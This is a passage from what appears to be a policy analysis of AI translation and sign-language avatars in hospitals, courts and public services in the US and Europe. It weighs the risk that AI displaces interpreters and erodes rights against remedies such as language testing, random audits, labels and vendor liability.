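Take 1,000 Spanish-speaking families, of whom 200 already get human translation, and let *u* be 1. At the start, about 824 families have a harmful failure. Moving everyone to AI cuts that to 235, while keeping the translators for the 200 and using AI for the other 800 cuts it to 212. Nearly all the benefit comes from reaching the 800 families who had no translation, which is the best argument for introducing a Spanish tool before it is perfect. But if the hospital drops its translators, failures among the 200 families who had them roughly double, from about 24 to 47. Those may be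 the families whose children have the most complicated care, since hospitals tend to save translators for such cases.

The comparison with current practice also has the weakness of favouring institutions that have neglected their duty. The less a hospital translated before, the lower its *h* and the more easily any tool passes. Human coverage can also rise. *Strategies to Increase Professional Interpreting in Clinical Settings* (Gutman, Rojas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed attempts to raise it. One American health system trained its staff, bought more video units, hired interpreters and banned the use of relatives. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of its sites that used untrained interpreters in fewer than 10% of encounters rose from 41% to 59%. This was real progress, but it took six years and two-fifths of the sites still missed that threshold.

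Hospital translators could benefit from AI. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, describe translation teams so overloaded that some patients never get their documents. They want software to draft the text as soon as a doctor requests a translation, so that translators can focus on corrections and harder work. They also report that translators fear for their jobs, and would keep the federal review requirement partly for that reason.

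The fear has some basis. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets from 2010 to 2023 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Demand for Foreign Language Skills* (2025). They found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more, and they estimate that this left the country with about 28,000 fewer translator jobs. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI. The union's translators mostly work on books, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. Neither source separates hospitals or courts from the rest of the market, where no law requires a qualified human.

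There is less evidence on public interpreting budgets, and most of it concerns what institutions intend to do. The Irish Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting and is considering AI to save money (Murphy, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*, 2026). St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in a year, or about 26 times a day, and has asked technology companies for quotations (Carlow Nationalist, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, 2026). A hospital with that many bookings surely has other patients who needed an interpreter and didn't get one, so a tool there could help those patients, replace human interpreters, or do both.

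*Lost in translation*, an Irish Times column (Emerson, 2026), welcomes AI translation and argues that if it can work in an emergency department, it can work in most places. That is persuasive for a reception desk or a housing office, but less so for a court, where a case can depend on whether a witness said "I" or "we" and nobody will repeat the question an hour later.

Cuts to human provision are also hard to reverse. In 2012 the Ministry of Justice in England and Wales moved court interpreting to a single contractor at lower rates of pay, and many experienced interpreters refused to work for it. In the first month the contractor filled 58% of bookings, against a target of 98%. This change did not involve AI, but a court that replaced its interpreters with software could face the same shortage if it later wanted them back. The risk is greatest in less common languages, where losing a few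 bookings a week may lead an interpreter to look for other work.

### Sign-language avatars and the erosion of rights

Deaf people have thought about this problem for longer than most. A sign-language avatar is an animated figure that automatically signs text or speech. In *Deaf in AI*, De Meulder (2025), a deaf scholar in Utrecht, considered the technology too undeveloped for broad use in January 2025 but expected it to advance quickly. She worries about what institutions will do once they judge it good enough.

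She uses the term "slippery slope rights" for arrangements that deaf people first reject because of their limits and that institutions later treat as normal. Her main example is video interpreting in hospitals. Avatars could spread in the same way, from train announcements and hotel desks, where mistakes do little harm, to hospitals and courts. Each step would seem reasonable compared with the one before. A government that sees interpreters as expensive and hard to book might then stop funding them.

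Accessibility law can speed this up. The European Accessibility Act covers access to broadcasting services, and De Meulder reports that developers cite the Act and a shortage of interpreters to justify avatars for live television, despite what deaf communities prefer. There is some case for avatars here, because coverage is so low. The BBC, for example, has to provide signing on only 5% of its programmes. Using avatars on some of the other 95% would leave no one worse off, provided that the 5% kept its human signers.

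Developers often train signing avatars on television footage of interpreters, most of whom are hearing people who learned to sign as adults. When they interpret, they sign differently from the way deaf people sign to each other. An avatar may therefore reproduce signing that many deaf viewers already find harder to follow, and hearing officials who approve the purchase won't notice.

De Meulder takes the appeal of AI seriously. A deaf researcher with good access to interpreters told her that AI "might finally free us from this system", with its bookings, costs and loss of privacy. Someone discussing a medical problem may well prefer an imperfect speech-to-text app to having an interpreter they don't know in the room. In interviews she cites, deaf Europeans tended to accept AI for short, one-way or low-stakes information and to want an interpreter for long or important conversations.

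She replies that one person's choice affects what others can get. People who read well and own good phones can manage with captions. If they stop booking interpreters, officials may conclude that demand has fallen, and people who can't manage with captions lose a service they depend on. The evidence that this has begun is only anecdotal. She reports that services in some European countries increasingly tell young deaf adults to use speech-to-text apps when their allotted interpreting hours run out. An app is better than nothing when the hours have run out, but over several years it could give the authority a reason never to raise the allotment. No study has yet followed those budgets to find out.

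### Could cheap AI widen the duty?

Cheap AI could also strengthen people's rights. Many access laws excuse an institution from steps that would cost it too much, and that excuse gets weaker as the cost of complying falls. Under the ADA, the excuse is an "undue burden", meaning significant difficulty or expense relative to the institution's resources. The European equivalent is a "disproportionate burden", and a service provider that relies on it must reassess the claim at least every five years.

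The cost of captioning can affect whether lectures stay public at all. In 2016 the Justice Department found that many of the free online lectures from the University of California, Berkeley lacked proper captions. The university cited the expense of fixing them, and in 2017 it withdrew more than 20,000 recordings from public view. Everyone else lost the lectures without any benefit to deaf people. Software could now caption the whole collection for very little money, so a university would find it much harder to cite expense as a reason.

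The same reasoning could apply to languages. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights wants Congress to consider a test for when programmes must provide language help. The test would weigh how many people need the help, how often they use the programme, how important the programme is to them, and the "resources available and costs". A county with 40 Hmong-speaking residents might reasonably decline to pay $48 to translate a notice, but it would have a weaker excuse if a usable translation cost 50 cents.

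The answer depends on whether the service is usable. A bad translation doesn't meet the legal duty, however little it costs. And if a regulator decides that AI is good enough to require from a county that offered nothing, a hospital that employs translators can cite the same decision to let them go. The ADA gives some protection against this. A government body must give primary consideration to the kind of help a disabled person asks for, although it may provide something else that is equally effective. A private business has more freedom to choose.

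The argument is also largely untested in court, and so far the Justice Department has reasoned the opposite way. It postponed its website rule partly because AI could not yet repair pages reliably, a justification that will weaken as the tools improve.

AI translation corrected by a human translator may be a better way to widen the duty to translate than raw AI output. By the Californian vendors' estimates, a sheet that costs $48 to translate professionally would cost about $14 to $24 this way. A hospital that has always said it can't afford professional translation would then have to explain why it can't afford the lower price, at least in languages where the AI draft is good enough to be worth correcting.

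## What would make institutions provide good service rather than the cheapest?

A hospital seldom has to explain why it chose the cheapest translation, because few people can spot a bad one and fewer can make the hospital fix it. In the United States, a complaint to a regulator, a lawsuit, an accreditation visit or an audit may expose a failure. Disabled people can use the courts far more easily than people with limited English proficiency (LEP) can.

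### Complaints to regulators

The HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces Section 1557. It investigates a complaint, tries to agree with the hospital on improvements, and can eventually cut off federal money or refer the case to the Justice Department. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, cutting off a hospital's money is extremely rare. Melanie Fontes Rainer, who directed the office from 2022 to 2025, pointed out that cutting off money affects how people get care. That is a good reason for restraint, but hospitals then have little reason to fear the heaviest penalty.

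The Commission could not find out how many language complaints the office receives or resolves, because HHS did not answer its questions. Across all languages and issues, the office received more than 34,000 privacy complaints and more than 18,000 civil rights complaints in the 2022 fiscal year. Divided among the 91 investigators it had in 2024, that would have been about 570 complaints each. A former director said a case could take four years. The backlog then doubled, from 6,532 cases at the end of the 2024 fiscal year to 13,274 in May 2025, after the number of investigators fell sharply.

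One of Chi-Ser Tran's clients in Philadelphia had to rely on Google Translate at her kidney specialist's office because nobody provided an interpreter. She complained to HHS and heard nothing until Tran contacted the agency about seven months later. After several more months, HHS wrote that it had closed the case because the practice had shut down.

The Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP, received 6,800 civil rights complaints between 2019 and 2024, and only 12 concerned language. The Commission considers this a positive sign, but adds that people who speak little English may not know their rights or be able to file a complaint. I give that explanation more weight because mistranslations are hard for users to detect.

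Schools answer to the Education Department, whose civil rights office has been resolving fewer cases. The San Antonio Observer reports that from March to December 2025, the office spent about a quarter of its $140 million budget on investigators who were barred from working while courts considered their dismissals. HHS announced a plan in May 2026 to split its own civil rights office into three divisions, one for civil rights, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr. to Reorganize Civil Rights Office With Religion Focus* (2026). This will help with language complaints only if the new division has enough investigators.

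### Lawsuits over language

Private lawsuits could make up for a slow regulator, but the Supreme Court ruled out the most useful kind in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama gave its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval, who spoke Spanish, argued that this had the effect of discriminating by national origin. The Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, which left only the government to enforce federal rules against discriminatory effects.

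An executive order in April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate liability for unintended discriminatory effects as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) said in a rule that followed that it would no longer pursue such cases under Title VI against organisations it funds, and HHS and the Education Department later adopted the same position. LeadingAge concludes that people with these claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI". In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security also withdrew its guidance on serving people with limited English proficiency, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

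The Justice Department argues that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, and that the effects rules pushed institutions to treat people differently by race to avoid liability. It also objects that institutions had to pay for studies of their policies' effects. NHeLP, a health law organisation, replies that the rules let communities challenge barriers that look neutral. For translation, the studies may have been the most valuable part of the old rules, because a hospital that never compares its Spanish and Somali error rates won't find out if one is many times the other.

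HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. But a hospital that starts using an untested Somali tool to save money probably doesn't intend to harm Somali speakers. Courts sometimes treat deliberate indifference as intent, but generally only with proof that the institution knew about the problem. A hospital that never tests its tool is therefore legally safer than one that tests it and ignores the results.

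The duty under Section 1557 to provide meaningful access doesn't depend on intent, and HHS can still enforce it, but patients have more trouble doing so themselves. Section 1557 uses the enforcement methods of older statutes, including Title VI, and several federal courts have applied the *Sandoval* limit to it. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court also ruled out damages for emotional distress under Section 1557 and Section 504. The plaintiff was a deaf and legally blind woman whose physical therapy provider had refused her a sign language interpreter. A patient who suffers humiliation or fear but no financial loss may now win a case and receive almost no money.

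### Why disability cases reach court more often

The ADA lets a disabled customer sue a business directly for an order to provide access, and a business that loses generally pays the customer's lawyer. California law adds at least $4,000 in damages for each offence. Evidence is also easy to get, because a lawyer can run a free checker on a public website and find faults within minutes. A mistranslated discharge sheet is harder to detect, since the patient's family has it at home and it takes a translator to assess.

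Web accessibility lawsuits are common. The threat of being sued gets managers' attention, but some businesses respond by buying an accessibility overlay instead of repairing their websites. Private lawsuits improve quality most when the cheapest way to avoid one is to fix the service.

### What accreditors ask for

The Joint Commission is a private body that accredits most American hospitals, and its inspectors could look for bad translations without waiting for a complaint. But Goal 7 of its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect since January 2026, only requires hospitals to provide interpreting and translation "as necessary". The goal sets no accuracy standard, and this requirement lacks the "documentation is required" mark that many others carry.

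Goal 4 may be more useful. It requires a hospital to break down its quality and safety data by patients' characteristics, write a plan to reduce at least one disparity, and report progress every year to its leaders and staff. Preferred language is only one of the suggested characteristics, so a hospital could choose age or rural residence and never look at language. The goal also doesn't require the hospital to publish anything.

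Lee Health, a hospital system in Florida, tracks readmissions and patients' understanding of discharge instructions and prescriptions by language, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Language Access Will Define Hospital Compliance in 2026*. These measures are much closer to what a patient needs than a count of translated pages. Lee Health reports improvements in readmissions and length of stay, but it also built interpreters into its clinical routine, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the tracking.

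### Paying for the service

If an insurer or government pays for translation, a hospital no longer saves money by leaving it out. Medicaid already shares the cost of interpreters with states that choose to cover them. But the payment has to depend on quality. Suppose an insurer pays $20 for each translated sheet. That would roughly cover an AI draft corrected by a translator, which costs about $15 to $24. An unchecked draft costs perhaps 50 cents, so the hospital would keep about $19.50 a sheet by skipping the review.

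The insurer could pay only for sheets with a record of a qualified translator's corrections, as the FCC pays its higher caption rate only for time when an assistant is actively working. But a careless review would still earn as much as a careful one, because the insurer would be paying for the translator's time. At 10,000 sheets a year, this would cost $200,000, which would have to come from a health budget.

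Government can also supply translations itself. The Commission on Civil Rights recommends that federal agencies translate standard documents and share them with the organisations they fund. Translating a 243-word template into 15 languages would cost about $730, no matter how many of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals used it. This is probably the best value of any proposal here, but it doesn't cover instructions that a doctor types for one patient.

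### Testing each language before use

A test before launch can stop a bad tool from reaching anyone. It has to cover each language separately. For other services, it has to cover each group of users separately, such as people with strong accents or people who use screen readers. The Seattle study is a good model because it used the hospital's own documents and blinded graders.

Hospitals already accept this principle for simple laboratory tests. Under the Joint Commission's Goal 10, a hospital's written policy must bar staff from reporting a patient's result unless quality control is acceptable. One approved way to assess staff is to have them test a blind specimen, which is similar to planting an error in a translation to test its reviewer. The goals include no comparable requirement for checking machine-translated dosing instructions before a hospital gives them to a parent.

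A test of 30 sheets would cost perhaps $1,500 a language, or $60,000 for a tool that offers 40 languages. A small hospital can't afford that, and having every hospital repeat the work would be wasteful. A state agency or group of hospitals could test the common tools and share the results. CHCF, a California health foundation, expects adoption to remain fragmented without clearer guidance and quality benchmarks.

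The main weakness is that vendors keep updating their models, so a tool that passed in January may behave differently by June. The changes are usually improvements, but not in every language. If the test documents become public, they may also end up in the next model's training data and make that model look better than it is.

### Publishing error rates from random audits

Audits still work when AI models change because they check the sheets patients received. Suppose 10% of a hospital's Somali sheets contain a serious error and an auditor picks 30 at random. The chance that none of the 30 has a serious error is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the audit has about a 96% chance of including at least one faulty sheet.

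Retranslating 30 sheets of 243 words each at 20 cents a word costs $1,458, plus the cost of having someone compare the two versions and judge how serious the differences are. A translator could instead check the existing versions against the English in about seven hours, which may be cheaper, but a fresh translation keeps the auditor from being swayed by a fluent draft.

| Share of sheets with a serious error | Chance that 30 sheets include one ($1,458) | Chance that 100 sheets include one ($4,860) |
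|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

An audit of 30 sheets can expose a bad service but is too small to rank hospitals. If the auditor finds three faulty sheets, the true rate of faulty sheets could be from about 2% to 27%. Measuring a 10% rate to within three percentage points takes about 384 sheets, which would cost roughly $18,700 to retranslate. But 13 hospitals with the same tool could each audit 30 sheets and pool the results to measure fairly precisely how the tool performs in their languages.

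Auditing 15 languages a year would cost one hospital about $22,000, less than a twentieth of what full human translation cost in the earlier example. Publishing the error rate gives patients' groups, insurers and regulators something better to examine than a policy document. But a hospital could be tempted to lower that rate by translating only appointment reminders, so it should also publish what it translates.

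The EU already requires something similar for public bodies' websites and apps. Each member country must monitor a sample of them for accessibility and publish a report every three years. Most of the sample gets only an automated check, which misses many faults, but a smaller part gets a thorough one.

The strongest American proposal is the *Language Access for All Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Andy Kim, Mazie Hirono and Kirsten Gillibrand. It would require federal agencies to publish the error rates of their AI language tools every year and to answer complaints within 60 days. Each agency's inspector general would audit the tools at least every two years. People could also sue over violations, and *Sandoval* would not block these lawsuits for the programmes the bill covers.

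The bill would cover only programmes that federal agencies run themselves, so it would apply to a Veterans Affairs hospital but not to Seattle Children's, a county office or a school. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The Commission on Civil Rights made broader but weaker recommendations in its May 2026 report. It wants Congress to consider writing President Clinton's language order into law, and agencies to staff their civil rights offices well enough to handle language complaints promptly. It also recommends human reviewers for AI translations, a second translator or other checker for every translation, and periodic accuracy reviews. These steps are sensible, but the Commission doesn't propose a maximum error rate or ask anyone to publish one, and it can't require agencies to follow its recommendations.

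### A human on request, and a label that says when to ask

A right to ask for a human lets an institution use AI for most people and keep interpreters for those who want them. If 1,000 of 10,000 families asked for a ten-minute telephone call about their discharge sheet, the calls would cost $20,000 to $50,000 a year at current prices. The EU's consumer credit rules give borrowers a similar right after an automated assessment, and TDI wants one for captioned calls.

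People have to know about the right and be able to use it. Gabriela Galicia, who runs the Street Level Health Project in Oakland, told the Commission that many people don't know they can ask for an interpreter, and that some who ask don't get one. Asking is hard for someone who speaks no English. The right is also of little use if the institution has let its interpreting contracts lapse. The Commission recommends contracting with several interpreting services to reduce waiting times.

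A parent who sees nothing wrong with a fluent translation has no reason to ask for help, but a label could give her one. It should say in Somali that a computer translated the page and nobody checked it, and list a number to call before giving any medicine. A human should translate the label, which costs almost nothing because the wording never changes.

Since 2025, clinics and hospitals in California that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health have been legally required to say so and explain how to reach a person. The requirement exempts messages that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed, even if that professional is not a translator. It's unclear how far the law covers AI translations of something a doctor wrote.

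Labels on unreviewed text would be most useful where a wrong instruction does more harm than an unreadable one. For example, a parent whom the label prompts to call about a dose may catch an error in time. If labels appear on every page, people stop noticing them. An institution may also treat the label as permission to skip review. Regulators could reduce that risk by allowing labelled, unreviewed text only for material that doesn't need review.

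### Sharing liability with vendors

The vendor knows most about how its tool fails and can fix a fault for every customer at once. But software contracts commonly limit what the vendor pays for a harmful error, leaving the hospital with most of the cost. If the vendor had to share that cost, it would have a stronger reason to test its tool in Somali before selling it. The order against accessiBe punished false advertising, which is a narrower remedy than making a vendor pay for harm its tool causes.

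A new EU directive goes further by treating software as a product. Member countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and the directive covers products sold after that date. People injured by defective software will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume part of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it could help a child who received the wrong dose, but not a family that lost benefits because of a mistranslated deadline.

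Liability still depends on somebody noticing the error and connecting it to the harm, which is the hardest step for people who rely on translation. Vendors may raise their prices or stop offering the languages in which they make the most mistakes. They can also require in the contract that a qualified translator check every page, knowing that many customers won't do it. A hospital could negotiate a better contract that ties the vendor's fee to the results of the random audits.

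### Do strict rules lead to no service at all?

All these remedies cost money, and an institution can sometimes avoid the cost by withdrawing the service, as Berkeley did when it took down its lectures instead of captioning them. Regulators can also relax requirements because of their cost. In 2020, HHS repealed its requirement for notices in 15 languages and its standards for video interpreting because it thought the costs outweighed the benefits. It also let providers weigh the number of people with limited English proficiency and the available resources, to avoid "undue burdens" on small organisations. The 2024 rule reversed these changes.

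The Commission's website survey fits the objection too. Only about 7% of hospital sites relied solely on a machine-translation button, compared with about 44% of county sites, which aren't subject to the health care rule on human review. That rule may have discouraged hospitals from adding buttons. But the survey has no figures from before the rule, and hospitals and counties differ in many other ways, so the evidence is weak. The same regulations seem to have led most hospitals to post notices in more than ten languages, which suggests that hospitals respond well to a rule when compliance is cheap and easy to see.

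Joann Lee, a legal aid lawyer in Los Angeles, argues that leniency causes the withdrawal. She told the Commission that letting institutions weigh numbers and resources gives them an "out". A telephone service provides interpreters in the same way whether a county has 40 speakers of a language or 40,000, so a small population is a poor excuse for refusing to call. This argument is persuasive for interpreting, which institutions pay for by the minute, but less so for written documents, because each new language adds a cost however few people read it.

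The Senate bill shows how a strict rule could backfire. It would require a qualified translator or interpreter to verify any use of AI translation by a federal agency. The National Weather Service translates its forecasts automatically in about a minute, so if verification had to come first, tornado warnings in Spanish could be delayed while a translator checked them. The bill's waiver for undue burdens might not help, because it covers agencies' technical standards and the verification requirement is in a separate part of the text. An exception for urgent messages, with a check soon afterwards, would solve most of this problem.

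The bill also bars agencies from replacing qualified translators with AI, which protects people who already have good service. It doesn't specify whether leaving a post empty after a translator retires counts as replacement. School districts can already reduce special-education spending by leaving posts empty when staff retire.

For hospitals that offered no translation before, a regulator could accept tested and labelled AI as partial compliance and penalise it less than English-only sheets. Hospitals that already employ translators could cut human work only after showing that their audited error rates had not risen. They would need a record of their past service to show this, so the first audit would have to come before the switch to AI.
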